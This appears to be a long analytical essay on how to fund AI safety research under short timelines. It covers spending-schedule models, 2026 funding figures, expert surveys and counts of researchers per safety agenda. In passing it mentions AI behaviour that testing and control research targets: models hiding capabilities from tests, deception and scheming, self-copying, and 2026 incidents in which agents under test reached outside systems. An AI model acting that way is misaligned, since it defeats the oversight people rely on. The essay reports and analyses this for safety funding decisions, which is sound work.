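The growth rate of money, r, starts at 20 per cent and falls towards 8.5 per cent. Research loses 3 per cent of its value a year as the technology changes. Influence fades at 25 per cent a year, which halves it every 2.8 years, because the companies where a funder has contacts may lose their lead. The term I^0.3 means that people who already have influence can get more of it cheaply. The factor c falls as others compete for the same influence. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy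 2 per cent as much.

Research and influence together determine *preparedness*, S:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ is how easily research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is far below zero, preparedness depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer. For example, a good safety method is no use if no company will adopt it. Cook chose a ρ of 0.3, which lets each partly make up for a lack of the other.

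The chance that things go well if AGI arrives at time t is a logistic function of preparedness at that time, the same S-shaped curve that gave the pessimist a reason to prepare for late arrival:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l is the steepness of the curve. The copy on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website shows only the denominator of the formula, which would give probabilities above 1.

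Finally, the funder maximises the chance of success over all possible arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt, from now onwards

The function p(t) is the funder's AI timeline. The discount rate d, set at 2 per cent a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless, so success in 2100 counts for 21 per cent as much as success in 2022. No formula gives the best schedule, so a computer has to search for it. The two researchers warn that the search sometimes finds a schedule that is good but not the best.

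### What the model recommends

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25 per cent in the easy case, 10 per cent in the medium case and 4 per cent in the hard case. The curve is also flatter in the harder cases. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show the resulting gain in the discounted chance of success over a funder who spends 4 per cent a year indefinitely, split equally between research and influence.

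| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (gain 38%) | 30% (gain 39%) | 35% (gain 12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (gain 18%) | 12% (gain 15%) | 8% (gain 6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (gain 12%) | 10% (gain 12%) | 5% (gain 2%) |

The gains are relative, so a 15 per cent gain would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to 23 per cent. The spending rates are approximate, and the essay is inconsistent about the hard cases. Elsewhere it gives 6 per cent for 2040 and both 6.5 and 9 per cent for 2050. All of these are above the AI risk community's spending rate at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3 per cent.

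A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AI is likely to come early and the slowest if it is likely to come late. A funder with decades left can let money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but one with eight years left can't wait that long. If the problem is hard, the funder with eight years probably doesn't get far up the curve even by spending quickly, which would explain why the highest spending rate in the table brings a gain of only 12 per cent.

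The model's funder also saves more when it has a tenth of the money, and spends at a much higher rate when it has ten times as much. Under the standard inputs, 10 per cent more starting money raised the chance of success by about 5 per cent, and 50 per cent more raised it by about 22 per cent. Raising the chance of success by 15 per cent through better timing is therefore worth roughly as much as a third more money.

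Cook and Corlouer also looked for cases in which a funder whose median forecast for AGI is 2030 should still save for late arrival. Saving is only occasionally right in this situation. It requires a very low chance of success now, a steep improvement that the funder could reach within a few decades, and a low discount rate. Influence must also either stay affordable or not matter much. In their example, AGI that arrived immediately would go well only 0.1 per cent of the time. This supports the earlier conclusion that giving up on early arrival makes sense only for people who are almost certain it would end in disaster.

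The opposite bet is to spend fast despite a median forecast of 2050. In the model, this is better when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or is about to become expensive. If governments and large corporations are about to start competing for influence over AI developers, a funder may have only a few years to buy any. The two researchers wanted more people to study this bet because, unlike the other one, it is available only now.

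### The guesses behind the rates

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook estimated them himself and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more".

The assumptions about diminishing returns are among the most important. The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 apply to each year's spending, so in the model, spending a fortune in one year and little in the next achieves less than spreading the same money more evenly. When Cook and Corlouer raised the powers to 0.45 and 0.3, the best schedule spent the money faster, as it does in the two-period example. They also held the powers constant over time, although they thought grantmakers in 2022 had too few good projects and could find more by helping to start them.

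Influence that a funder bought in late 2022 would have lost about 63 per cent of its value by late 2026, which is a reason to buy it shortly before AI arrives. But the price of influence is rising, which is a reason to buy early. For someone who expects AI within two or three years, both are reasons to buy now.

The model leaves out research that others would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer call its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. The funder's schedule hardly matters if universities and companies are going to solve the problem anyway. The model also assumes that spending can't change when AI arrives, so it doesn't count any benefit from campaigns for a slowdown. Cook and Corlouer thought funders had little chance of delaying an early arrival. The model also doesn't include better AI speeding up safety research unless the user adjusts the inputs, although agents that work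 for $4 an hour are a reason to save some money for later.

The main results also assume that nobody gets a clear warning. If funders learned that AGI was six months away and could spend a tenth of their money in that time, the chance of success rose by 36 per cent. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, it rose by 56 per cent. These two figures are less reliable than the rest because they depend on the unit used to count money, which should make no difference. Research grows as spending to the power 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, so counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies research before the warning by about 63 and research after it by far less.

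Cook later replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and looked for a spending schedule that did well across them. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, the best choice was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. He used few samples and allowed some spending after a warning, which probably lowered the rates. The result still suggests that the community was spending too little in 2022, but it only weakly supports rates as high as 35 per cent.

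The estimate of starting money soon went out of date. In October 2022 Cook counted $32.3 billion held by donors linked to effective altruism and assumed that at least $4 billion of it would go to AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune was $17 billion of that total, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Without him, the same 15 per cent share would have been about $2.3 billion, and the estimated growth of the donors' money since 2015 would have fallen from about 21 per cent a year to 6 or 7 per cent. Both changes lead to slower spending in the model. In the two-period example, however, lower returns are a reason to spend sooner, so the advice to spend more slowly when returns fall depends on the S-shaped curve.

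The nine cases are also dated. A median of 2030 was about eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote, and is about four years away now. None of their cases covers a funder whose median is two or three years away, and the pattern in the table suggests that such a funder should spend faster than 25 to 35 per cent a year.

### Money left over after AI arrives

Michael Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021) gives much lower spending rates. In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research would make it safe. If enough research has been done when AGI arrives, the funder spends the remaining money in a much better world, and the value of that money is the logarithm of the amount. Otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worthless.

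The model's recommended spending rate never exceeds 5 per cent a year. If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, the rate peaks at about 3 per cent. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 per cent a year. If it is ten years away, the funder should spend 5 per cent a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2 per cent if AGI still hasn't arrived.

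Much of the gap between the two models comes from how they value leftover money. In Cook and Corlouer's model, leftover money is worth nothing to the funder. An earlier draft of Dickens's model made the same assumption, and its funder spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all that remained. Dickens changed the assumption because a funder with nothing else to buy will obviously spend heavily on safety. He also assumes that money can turn into research instantly and on any scale, so his funder loses little by waiting. Cook and Corlouer's funder has to spread spending over many years and keep replacing influence as it fades.

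A logarithm also needs a zero point, and the choice can change how fast to spend. Suppose a funder has $4 billion and treats a remaining fortune of $1 million as worth nothing. Spending half the budget then reduces the value of survival by about 8 per cent, a small loss in exchange for a safer AGI. If the funder instead treats $1 billion as worth nothing, spending half reduces it by 50 per cent. Dickens presents his work as a toy model that tests whether shorter timelines should mean faster spending at all. It supports that claim much better than it supports the 5 per cent limit.

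The disagreement over whether money will be useful after AGI is therefore important. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a 2025 forum discussion, includes a case for saving. If AGI makes capital more productive and labour less valuable, savings could grow quickly while billions of people lose their jobs and need help. Animals might need help too. In the same discussion, Cook guessed that capital probably won't be useful after superintelligence, which favours giving more aggressively now.

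Both are speculating about an economy nobody has seen. The case for saving is mainly about poverty and animal welfare. A donor who cares only about preventing an AI catastrophe has little reason to value money left over afterwards, and should give more weight to Cook and Corlouer's model. A donor with several causes can save for the others without holding back the money meant for AI safety.

People can't save their working hours, but they can use them to train and recruit others. Dickens adapted his model to labour and found that, with a median AI arrival date of 2050 and a 20 per cent return on building capacity, the best plan was to do nothing but build capacity until 2050. He was unsure he had modelled the problem correctly. Cook and Corlouer's second model covers a community's whole capacity, including skills and trust. The best plan there is to use up 5 to 10 per cent of that capacity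 each year on immediately useful work if the median is 2030, and no more than about 3 per cent at first if it is later. These results depend on decades of growth, so they are poor guides for anyone who expects AI in 2028.

### What a better forecast is worth

If timelines affect how fast to spend, a funder could pay for better forecasts. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates what better forecasts would be worth. Cook found the best spending schedule for each of two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. He then calculated how much a funder who held the wrong forecast would gain by switching to the right one and its schedule.

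At medium difficulty, a funder who switched from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one raised the discounted chance of success by about 40 per cent (35 per cent in the detailed example). The opposite switch raised it by about 20 per cent. In the hard case, the most damaging mistake was to be confident in short timelines and wrong, presumably because the funder had already spent money that needed time to grow.

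The gain was close to zero when the funder's confidence in one forecast moved by less than 10 percentage points, and still very small when it moved from 40 to 60 per cent. The two-period example shows the same pattern. A funder who thinks early arrival is impossible spends 49 per cent of the budget in the first period. If the true chance is 90 per cent, correcting the mistake raises the expected research by 15 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a move between 20 and 50 per cent.

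Cook's results depend on the same guesses as the original model, and he was less confident in them than in his earlier results. They still suggest that funders should limit how long they argue about when AI will arrive. Whether AI has a 40 or a 50 per cent chance of arriving early should rarely change a budget. Evidence that could change the mind of someone who is almost certain is worth much more.

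### Funding at the end of 2026

Funders have sped up sharply since these models appeared. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

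Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform updated on 1 November, compares 13 funders. Many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m |
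| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m |
| Sum of the rows | $566m | $1,852m |

The sum has more than tripled in a year, but $1.85 billion is probably too high. Some money is counted twice, because funders give to one another. Macroscopic's figure is the upper limit for all its causes, which include animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants. However, the sum leaves out what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety, as well as $250 million of computing that the chipmaker Nvidia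 has promised researchers over five years.

It is hard to say whether this is fast enough by Cook and Corlouer's standard, because nobody knows how much capital to compare it with. $1.85 billion a year would be 35 per cent of $5.3 billion but only 5 per cent of $37 billion. Funders also commit money before the work is done. For example, Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three.

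People who work at AI companies may soon give much more money. Anthropic went public in the autumn at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, a gift worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. If the founders gave 15 per cent of their $112 billion to AI safety, the proportion Cook assumed in 2022, that would be about $17 billion, or roughly nine years of funding at the 2026 rate.

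This money is for every kind of cause, including global health and animal welfare, and its value depends on the share price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, well into the year when the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. A donor with very short timelines therefore can't count on the money arriving in time.

For donors who already have money, the expected influx is a reason to spend sooner. In the two-period example with p at 0.2, the funder should spend the entire budget in the first period if other donors will spend at least 83 per cent as much on research in the second. With p at 0.5, the threshold is 43 per cent. Coefficient Giving similarly expects money that organisations receive today to be worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It wants them to be large enough to use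 the new donations well.

The argument is weaker for gaps that the new donors are likely to avoid. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares may be reluctant to fund campaigns to restrict AI companies, and some organisations won't accept their money. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, according to Manifund. Coefficient Giving by default gives away any shares it receives from investing in AI companies, so it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. An independent donor who cares about such work can't assume that later money will replace their own, and may want to keep some of their budget in reserve.

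Shortages of people also limit how quickly funders can spend well. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its growth, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has shortened its investigations and now usually needs only one approval besides that of the grantmaker in charge. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions leave less time to notice a bad project, and neither spending model accounts for this. If a funder can't find enough good projects this year, hiring grantmakers and helping new organisations start will probably do more good than lowering its standards to meet a spending target.

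## How gaps are rated and counted in practice

To use the formula, grantmakers who need good projects quickly have to estimate the value, tractability and neglectedness of particular safety gaps. Some researchers have asked experts to rate research areas, mostly for value and tractability. Others have counted the people and papers already in each area, which gives a rough idea of neglectedness.

### The IAPS survey

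In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which ranks technical research areas. O'Brien and colleagues divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The paper gives the response rate as 10.6 per cent, but 53 out of 515 is 10.3 per cent.

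Respondents chose the subjects they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree":

- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million of extra targeted investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances on the area's underlying problems.

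O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
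| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top-ranked area had only three or four raters. If one of the three people who rated its importance had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", it would have dropped to sixth. The same change by one of the nine people who rated agent oversight would have moved that area only from fourth to fifth. The rating of the sixth-ranked area, which covers dangerous abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, is better supported still, because sixteen people rated it and they agreed more closely than the raters of agent oversight did.

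The ranking compares raters as well as areas, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published on each area and respondents then chose which areas to rate. One group of specialists may be more generous than another. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check whether people had favoured their own research. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements, which is less impressive if many were rating their own work.

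The published list of the 15 most promising areas contains a mistake. The paper says that every area on it averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but the safety of interactions between AI agents averaged 3.86 for tractability, and the study of how language models reason averaged 3.50. The list also omits two areas that met the standard: transparency and communication between agents, and aligning AI with several sets of values at once. The top ten are unaffected.

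The ranking omits 29 of the 105 areas because they received too few ratings. These include every area under privacy, fairness and accountability, such as ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. Tests of how well AI can do AI research are also missing, although forecasts at the end of 2026 depend heavily on that ability. Neglected areas are generally hard to assess with an expert survey because few people work on them, which leaves few experts to rate them.

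### What the questions leave out

The tractability statement gives the ranking a short horizon of two years from the survey, to early 2027. Research that would show no measurable progress by then should score badly, however valuable it might become later. Gap B in the earlier example would probably score badly because of its six-year delay. The ranking therefore suits a donor who expects transformative AI around 2027 better than one who expects it in 2040. Even the first donor should be careful, because measurable progress in a laboratory does not mean that any company has adopted the result.

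O'Brien and colleagues chose the amount and the time limit to match decisions that funders were facing, and they acknowledge that slower or more expensive work loses out. They list the areas with the largest differences between importance and tractability separately. Their summary counts eight of these, but their table has nine:

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Control of access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 4.75 | 2.75 |
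| Secure supply chains for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself or leaking its own data | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Secure storage of weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
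| Eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but doesn't report) | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI to help train stronger AI) | 4.00 | 3.22 |

The summary calls these areas "not tractable" at $10 million over two years, which is too strong. Only two of the nine areas averaged below 3, the score for "neutral". Most of the raters' averages show either doubt about what $10 million would achieve or mild optimism.

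The tractability scores still made a large difference to the ranking. Access control, which came 44th, would have tied for third if it had matched the top area's tractability score of 4.25. The same score would have moved eliciting latent knowledge from 39th to a tie for ninth. But a short horizon does not fully explain why theoretical work did badly. Embedded agency, which is part of agent foundations, came 59th, with 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. With 4.25 for tractability, it would have risen only to 28th, because its 11 raters also thought it less important.

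Many of the nine areas are security engineering, and they resemble the testing facility in the earlier example, which is useless if only half built. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes for them, lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, can now afford projects that the survey's wording excluded. It should ask for new tractability ratings that assume $100 million in funding before dismissing any of these areas. A donor who expects AI in 2027 has a harder problem, because extra money may not shorten a five-year programme to one year.

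The survey's importance statement sets a low threshold for severe harm, which includes both a cyberattack that costs $11 billion and human extinction. Someone who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover could therefore accept every answer in the survey and still need a different ranking. The scores also fall in a narrow range, as they tend to on five-point scales, and the best area has less than five times the promise of the worst.

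O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask respondents about neglectedness, but the fixed sum of $10 million may have led some to factor it into their scores. Spread over two years, that sum would multiply the budget of a field that spends $1 million a year by six, but would add only 5 per cent to the budget of a field that spends $100 million. A respondent who took the wording literally would therefore have given higher scores to small fields. But the respondents weren't given spending figures, and some may not have thought about existing budgets. A donor may therefore count neglectedness twice by dividing the promise scores by the size of each field, or leave it out by using the scores unchanged.

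The paper nonetheless concludes that tests for dangerous capabilities receive too little money for their importance. The survey offers little support for this. Of the 31 respondents who prioritized such work, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. The other 26 did not say this, though they may have agreed.

### Older ratings and a newer consensus

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated neglectedness in their 2022 guide to open problems. All four of their alignment problems received the maximum of three dots for both importance and neglectedness, so they differ only in tractability. Honesty, moral decision-making and avoiding excess power got two dots each for tractability, and automating research in moral philosophy got one. The ratings came from two people who were themselves working on at least one of the problems.

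The guide is more useful for two questions that the IAPS survey didn't cover. Hendrycks and Woodside considered how much ordinary AI progress would help with each problem, and so how much of it might get solved anyway. They expected more capable models to understand morality better, but also to get more reward from seeking power. They also asked whether solving a problem would make AI more capable in general. This is especially important when timelines are short, because research that speeds up AI shortens them further. The top area in the IAPS survey may have this drawback. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities would help advance dangerous ones, which could cancel out the safety benefit.

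A much larger group of experts drew up a list of priorities in 2026, without scoring them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May and appeared in July. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. They grouped research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and society's resilience to failures and misuse. They also listed the most urgent research for seven areas of policy:

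- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development

The list does not rank the seven areas or the research within them. A funder could use it to check for omissions but not to choose between, say, harder tests of cyber abilities and better screening of DNA orders.

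The drafting process also favoured ideas that most experts already accepted. The writers combined proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of priorities, sent the draft to the participants and revised it until it reflected broad agreement. This is a good way to find research that hardly anyone objects to, but a poor way to find ideas that most experts doubt, which are often neglected because of that doubt.

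Several priorities are new or more prominent than in the 2025 edition. Resilience now has its own section, because growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention is not enough. Casper and Mindermann report that open-weight models, which users can tamper with and run without oversight, are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

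The survey and the consensus both call for better tests of biological and cyber abilities, and for tests that a model cannot defeat by hiding what it can do. This agreement is some evidence that the work is valuable, since the two groups used different methods more than a year apart. But they drew on experts from overlapping fields, and neither group measured how many people were already doing this work.

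The survey and the Singapore group differ on *unlearning*, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. The survey's closest area ranked 67th out of 76, with averages of 3.00 for both importance and tractability from four or five raters. In 2026, the Singapore group listed the lasting removal of dangerous knowledge from open-weight models as a priority for biological security. The two judgements are compatible because the survey area also covered many other kinds of targeted changes to a model's behaviour. Unlearning may also be far more valuable for a model that anybody can download and modify than for one behind a company's safeguards.

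Casper and Mindermann also distinguish between a lack of research and a failure to use it. The survey's importance statement hides this distinction because it assumes that people will implement the solutions. The Singapore group considers the science of child safety fairly mature. The main things missing are common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A research grant would do little to close such a gap, and the money might be better spent on helping companies adopt the methods or campaigning for rules that require them.

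### Counting people and papers

The simplest way to estimate neglectedness is to count the money, staff, papers or separate research programmes already devoted to a gap. Money fits the formula best, but nobody publishes funding figures for most individual gaps. Staff numbers are the next best choice, because salaries make up much of the cost of research.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates staff for many parts of the field. It covers the year to the end of November 2025 and sorts about 800 papers, posts and other links into roughly 70 *agendas*, meaning groups of work with similar methods or aims. For some agendas, the IAPS survey has a similar area:

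| Agenda in the review | Full-time staff | Outputs listed | Rank of closest area in the IAPS survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that block harmful use of a model | 100+ | 6 | 51st |
| Tests for deception | 30–80 | 13 | 3rd |
| Tests for weapons of mass destruction | 10–50 | 6 | 2nd |
| Unlearning | 10–50 | 18 | 67th |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 | 15th |
| Defence against poisoned training data | 5–20 | 3 | 36th |
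| Tests for hidden messages in a model's output | 1–10 | 5 | No close match |

These estimates are good enough to show very large differences. More than 500 people, mostly at the big AI companies, work on what the review calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its behaviour. Between one and ten work on tests for hidden messages. Adding one researcher to each field would therefore increase the second by a percentage at least 50 times as large as the first.

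Smaller differences in neglectedness are mostly too uncertain to use. One more person would increase the number working on AI control by 20 per cent if five people work on it now, or by 2 per cent if 50 do. That tenfold range equals two points on 80,000 Hours' scale, so control might be far more neglected than tests for deception, or about as crowded.

Paper counts are a worse measure of neglect than staff counts. The review lists 22 outputs for control and only six for safeguards, though at least twice as many people work on safeguards. Much of that work takes place inside companies, which have products to protect and less reason to publish. A donor who counted papers would think safeguards were the more neglected of the two, but the staff estimates suggest that control is.

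Trends in the number of papers can mislead too. The review included about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year and says it searched harder in 2025, so most of the increase that year probably reflects the better search.

Overlap inflates the counts. One paper, on how models pass on behaviour through hidden signals in data, appears under three agendas. The list of 57 outputs for attacks on current models counts two papers twice and includes a funder's announcement of research it wants to support. Staff estimates for tests of deception, scheming and situational awareness each run to dozens, but adding them would count some researchers more than once.

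The review gives little information about the quality of the work it covers. Its contributors spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. Ten people who repeat a method that doesn't work add as much to the count as ten who are close to a solution, so a field could look crowded when hardly any useful work is being done on the problem. The review lists published criticisms of many agendas, which help readers spot such cases, but by its own account its coverage of these criticisms is poor.

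The review also contains errors. A commenter from AE Studio, which looks for neglected approaches to alignment, pointed out that the review linked to the company's work under three titles that did not exist. A criticism listed in the same entry also appeared to be invented. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced these errors. Arb Research used language models to filter and classify links, though it says that people wrote the review and checked the results. A donor who plans to rely on an entry should open its links first.

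The review's omissions are a bigger problem for anyone looking for gaps. It excludes policy, misuse and resilience, and uses only public information. Arb Research also admits that the review mostly captures clear work on well-defined problems. It is therefore most likely to miss early work on poorly defined problems, which might be what a neglected gap needs.

Counting agendas instead of people creates further difficulties. The companion page *Orthodox Problems* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) takes 13 problems from a list published in 2023 and counts the agendas that might help with each. Twenty-nine agendas address the risk that an AI's goals will not carry over to new situations, and 26 address the risk that a superintelligence will deceive its supervisors. Only six address AI's tendency to resist correction, and none address the possibility that a plan for preventing catastrophe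 would be too complex for people to understand.

A problem with a count of zero is not necessarily a good opportunity. The problem comes from one school of thought, and many researchers may not believe in it, while others may believe in it but have no idea how to start. The count also gives an agenda with more than 500 people the same weight as one with five, and many agendas count towards several problems. These limitations make the page a poor basis for scoring neglectedness, though it is a good source of questions about why nobody is working on a problem.

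Counts of current work leave out projects that are about to start. In spring 2025, Open Philanthropy was seeking proposals in 21 areas of technical safety and planned to spend $40 million on them, an average of about $1.9 million per area. O'Brien and colleagues mention this call in their discussion of hidden capabilities because two of the areas were close to that subject. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $1.9 million would pay a team of ten for nearly a year, enough to double a small field. A count of the staff in those areas that April would soon have been out of date.

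### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Steady growth in a field causes only minor error when a headcount is out of date. If the field grows by 20 per cent a year and returns are logarithmic, a two-year-old count overstates the value of an extra researcher by 44 per cent. That error is small compared with the tenfold uncertainty in staff estimates that range from 5 to 50.

Neglectedness ratings can go out of date faster when a field grows suddenly. At the start of 2025, few people had heard of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. By the end of the year, Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it and listed 17 outputs. Honest AI grew more slowly, but it did become less neglected, as Hendrycks and Woodside had expected. By 2025, 30 to 80 people were working on tests for deception alone.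 A donor still relying on the three-dot rating from 2022 would have been badly misled about how neglected the area was.

Estimates can be hard to date or even to find, as with those for secure environments for testing AI agents. These environments let an agent attempt realistic tasks while preventing it from affecting anything outside the test. In incidents in 2026, agents under test reached outside systems. Experts had given the problem some attention before then, but usually as part of something else.

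| Date | Closest category | Attention it received |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Confidential computing and isolated environments (IAPS survey) | 23rd of 76; importance 4.57, tractability 3.43; seven raters |
| Early 2025 | Preventing a model from copying itself or leaking its own data (IAPS survey) | 58th of 76; importance 4.00, tractability 2.75; four raters |
| Late 2025 | A confined AI might escape (*Orthodox Problems*) | Eight agendas |
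| May 2026 | Secure evaluation infrastructure (Singapore Consensus) | A section of its own, with no score |

None of these categories matches the gap. The survey's entry on isolated environments mainly covered protecting a model and its computations from theft and tampering, although it included sandboxes, which are restricted spaces for running software. A specialist could have scored it highly while thinking only about theft. The eight agendas on escape include unlearning, monitoring a model's written reasoning and testing whether a model can replicate itself. These could make an escape less likely or easier to predict, but people can work on them without building a safer place to run tests. Arb Research's review also left out highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, where some of the relevant engineers probably work.

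By May 2026 the Singapore group considered secure evaluation infrastructure important for all seven of its policy areas. Their summary emphasises giving independent evaluators secure access to companies' models. They treated sandboxes for agents as a separate priority, under the use of agents in the economy. Experts had therefore recognised both needs, but a donor would have found no estimate of how many people were working on either.

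The incidents gave companies a strong reason to work on the problem. If ten people had been building secure test environments and companies then assigned another 90, an extra researcher would do a tenth as much good as before, assuming logarithmic returns and no rise in the estimated value of the work.

How much the value should rise depends on how likely the donor already thought such an incident was. A donor who had put the chance at 2 per cent might now think the problem many times more serious, while one who had put it at 50 per cent should at most double that part of the estimate. The second donor might reasonably stop funding the gap as others begin to fund it.

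Public counts could take a long time to show such a change. A company that repairs its own test environments may publish nothing, both for security reasons and because the work isn't research. The 2025 review would still list eight agendas on escape, and a new edition might too, even if ten times as many engineers were working on the problem. Outsiders could also make the opposite mistake, assuming that the gap has closed because companies promised to improve their environments, when those companies have since moved the engineers to other work.

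Some parts of the gap will probably attract less money than others. A company has good reason to secure the tests it runs itself, but less reason to pay for environments that universities and small evaluators can use, or for outsiders to check its own environments. A donor at the end of 2026 should therefore estimate the neglectedness of each part separately. They could ask a few companies, evaluators and funders how many people have started work since the incidents, who has already promised money, and which parts nobody has taken on. A week of these conversations would probably be more useful than any of the scores from 2025.

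## What developers and safety researchers put first when time is short

Expert ratings compare gaps one at a time, but an AI company needs a set of measures that will work together by the time its systems become dangerous. Four plans from 2025 describe what such a company should do first if those systems arrive early. *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) is a personal sketch by Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy that has already shaped much of the company's safety research. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research wrote the fourth plan, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, for an imagined company called Magma.

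| Plan | Assumed date and milestone | Comes first | Put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | 2027: AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company | Readable reasoning, monitoring, AI control, research on scheming, tests, security | Basic research on interpretability and scalable oversight |
| Shah and colleagues | Plausibly by 2030: AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at many non-physical tasks | Measures against misuse and misalignment that fit present training methods | Superintelligence, drifting goals, long theoretical projects |
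| Anthropic | Plausibly within a couple of years: AI that automates much of AI research | Many separate ways to detect misalignment | A theory that predicts whether training will succeed |
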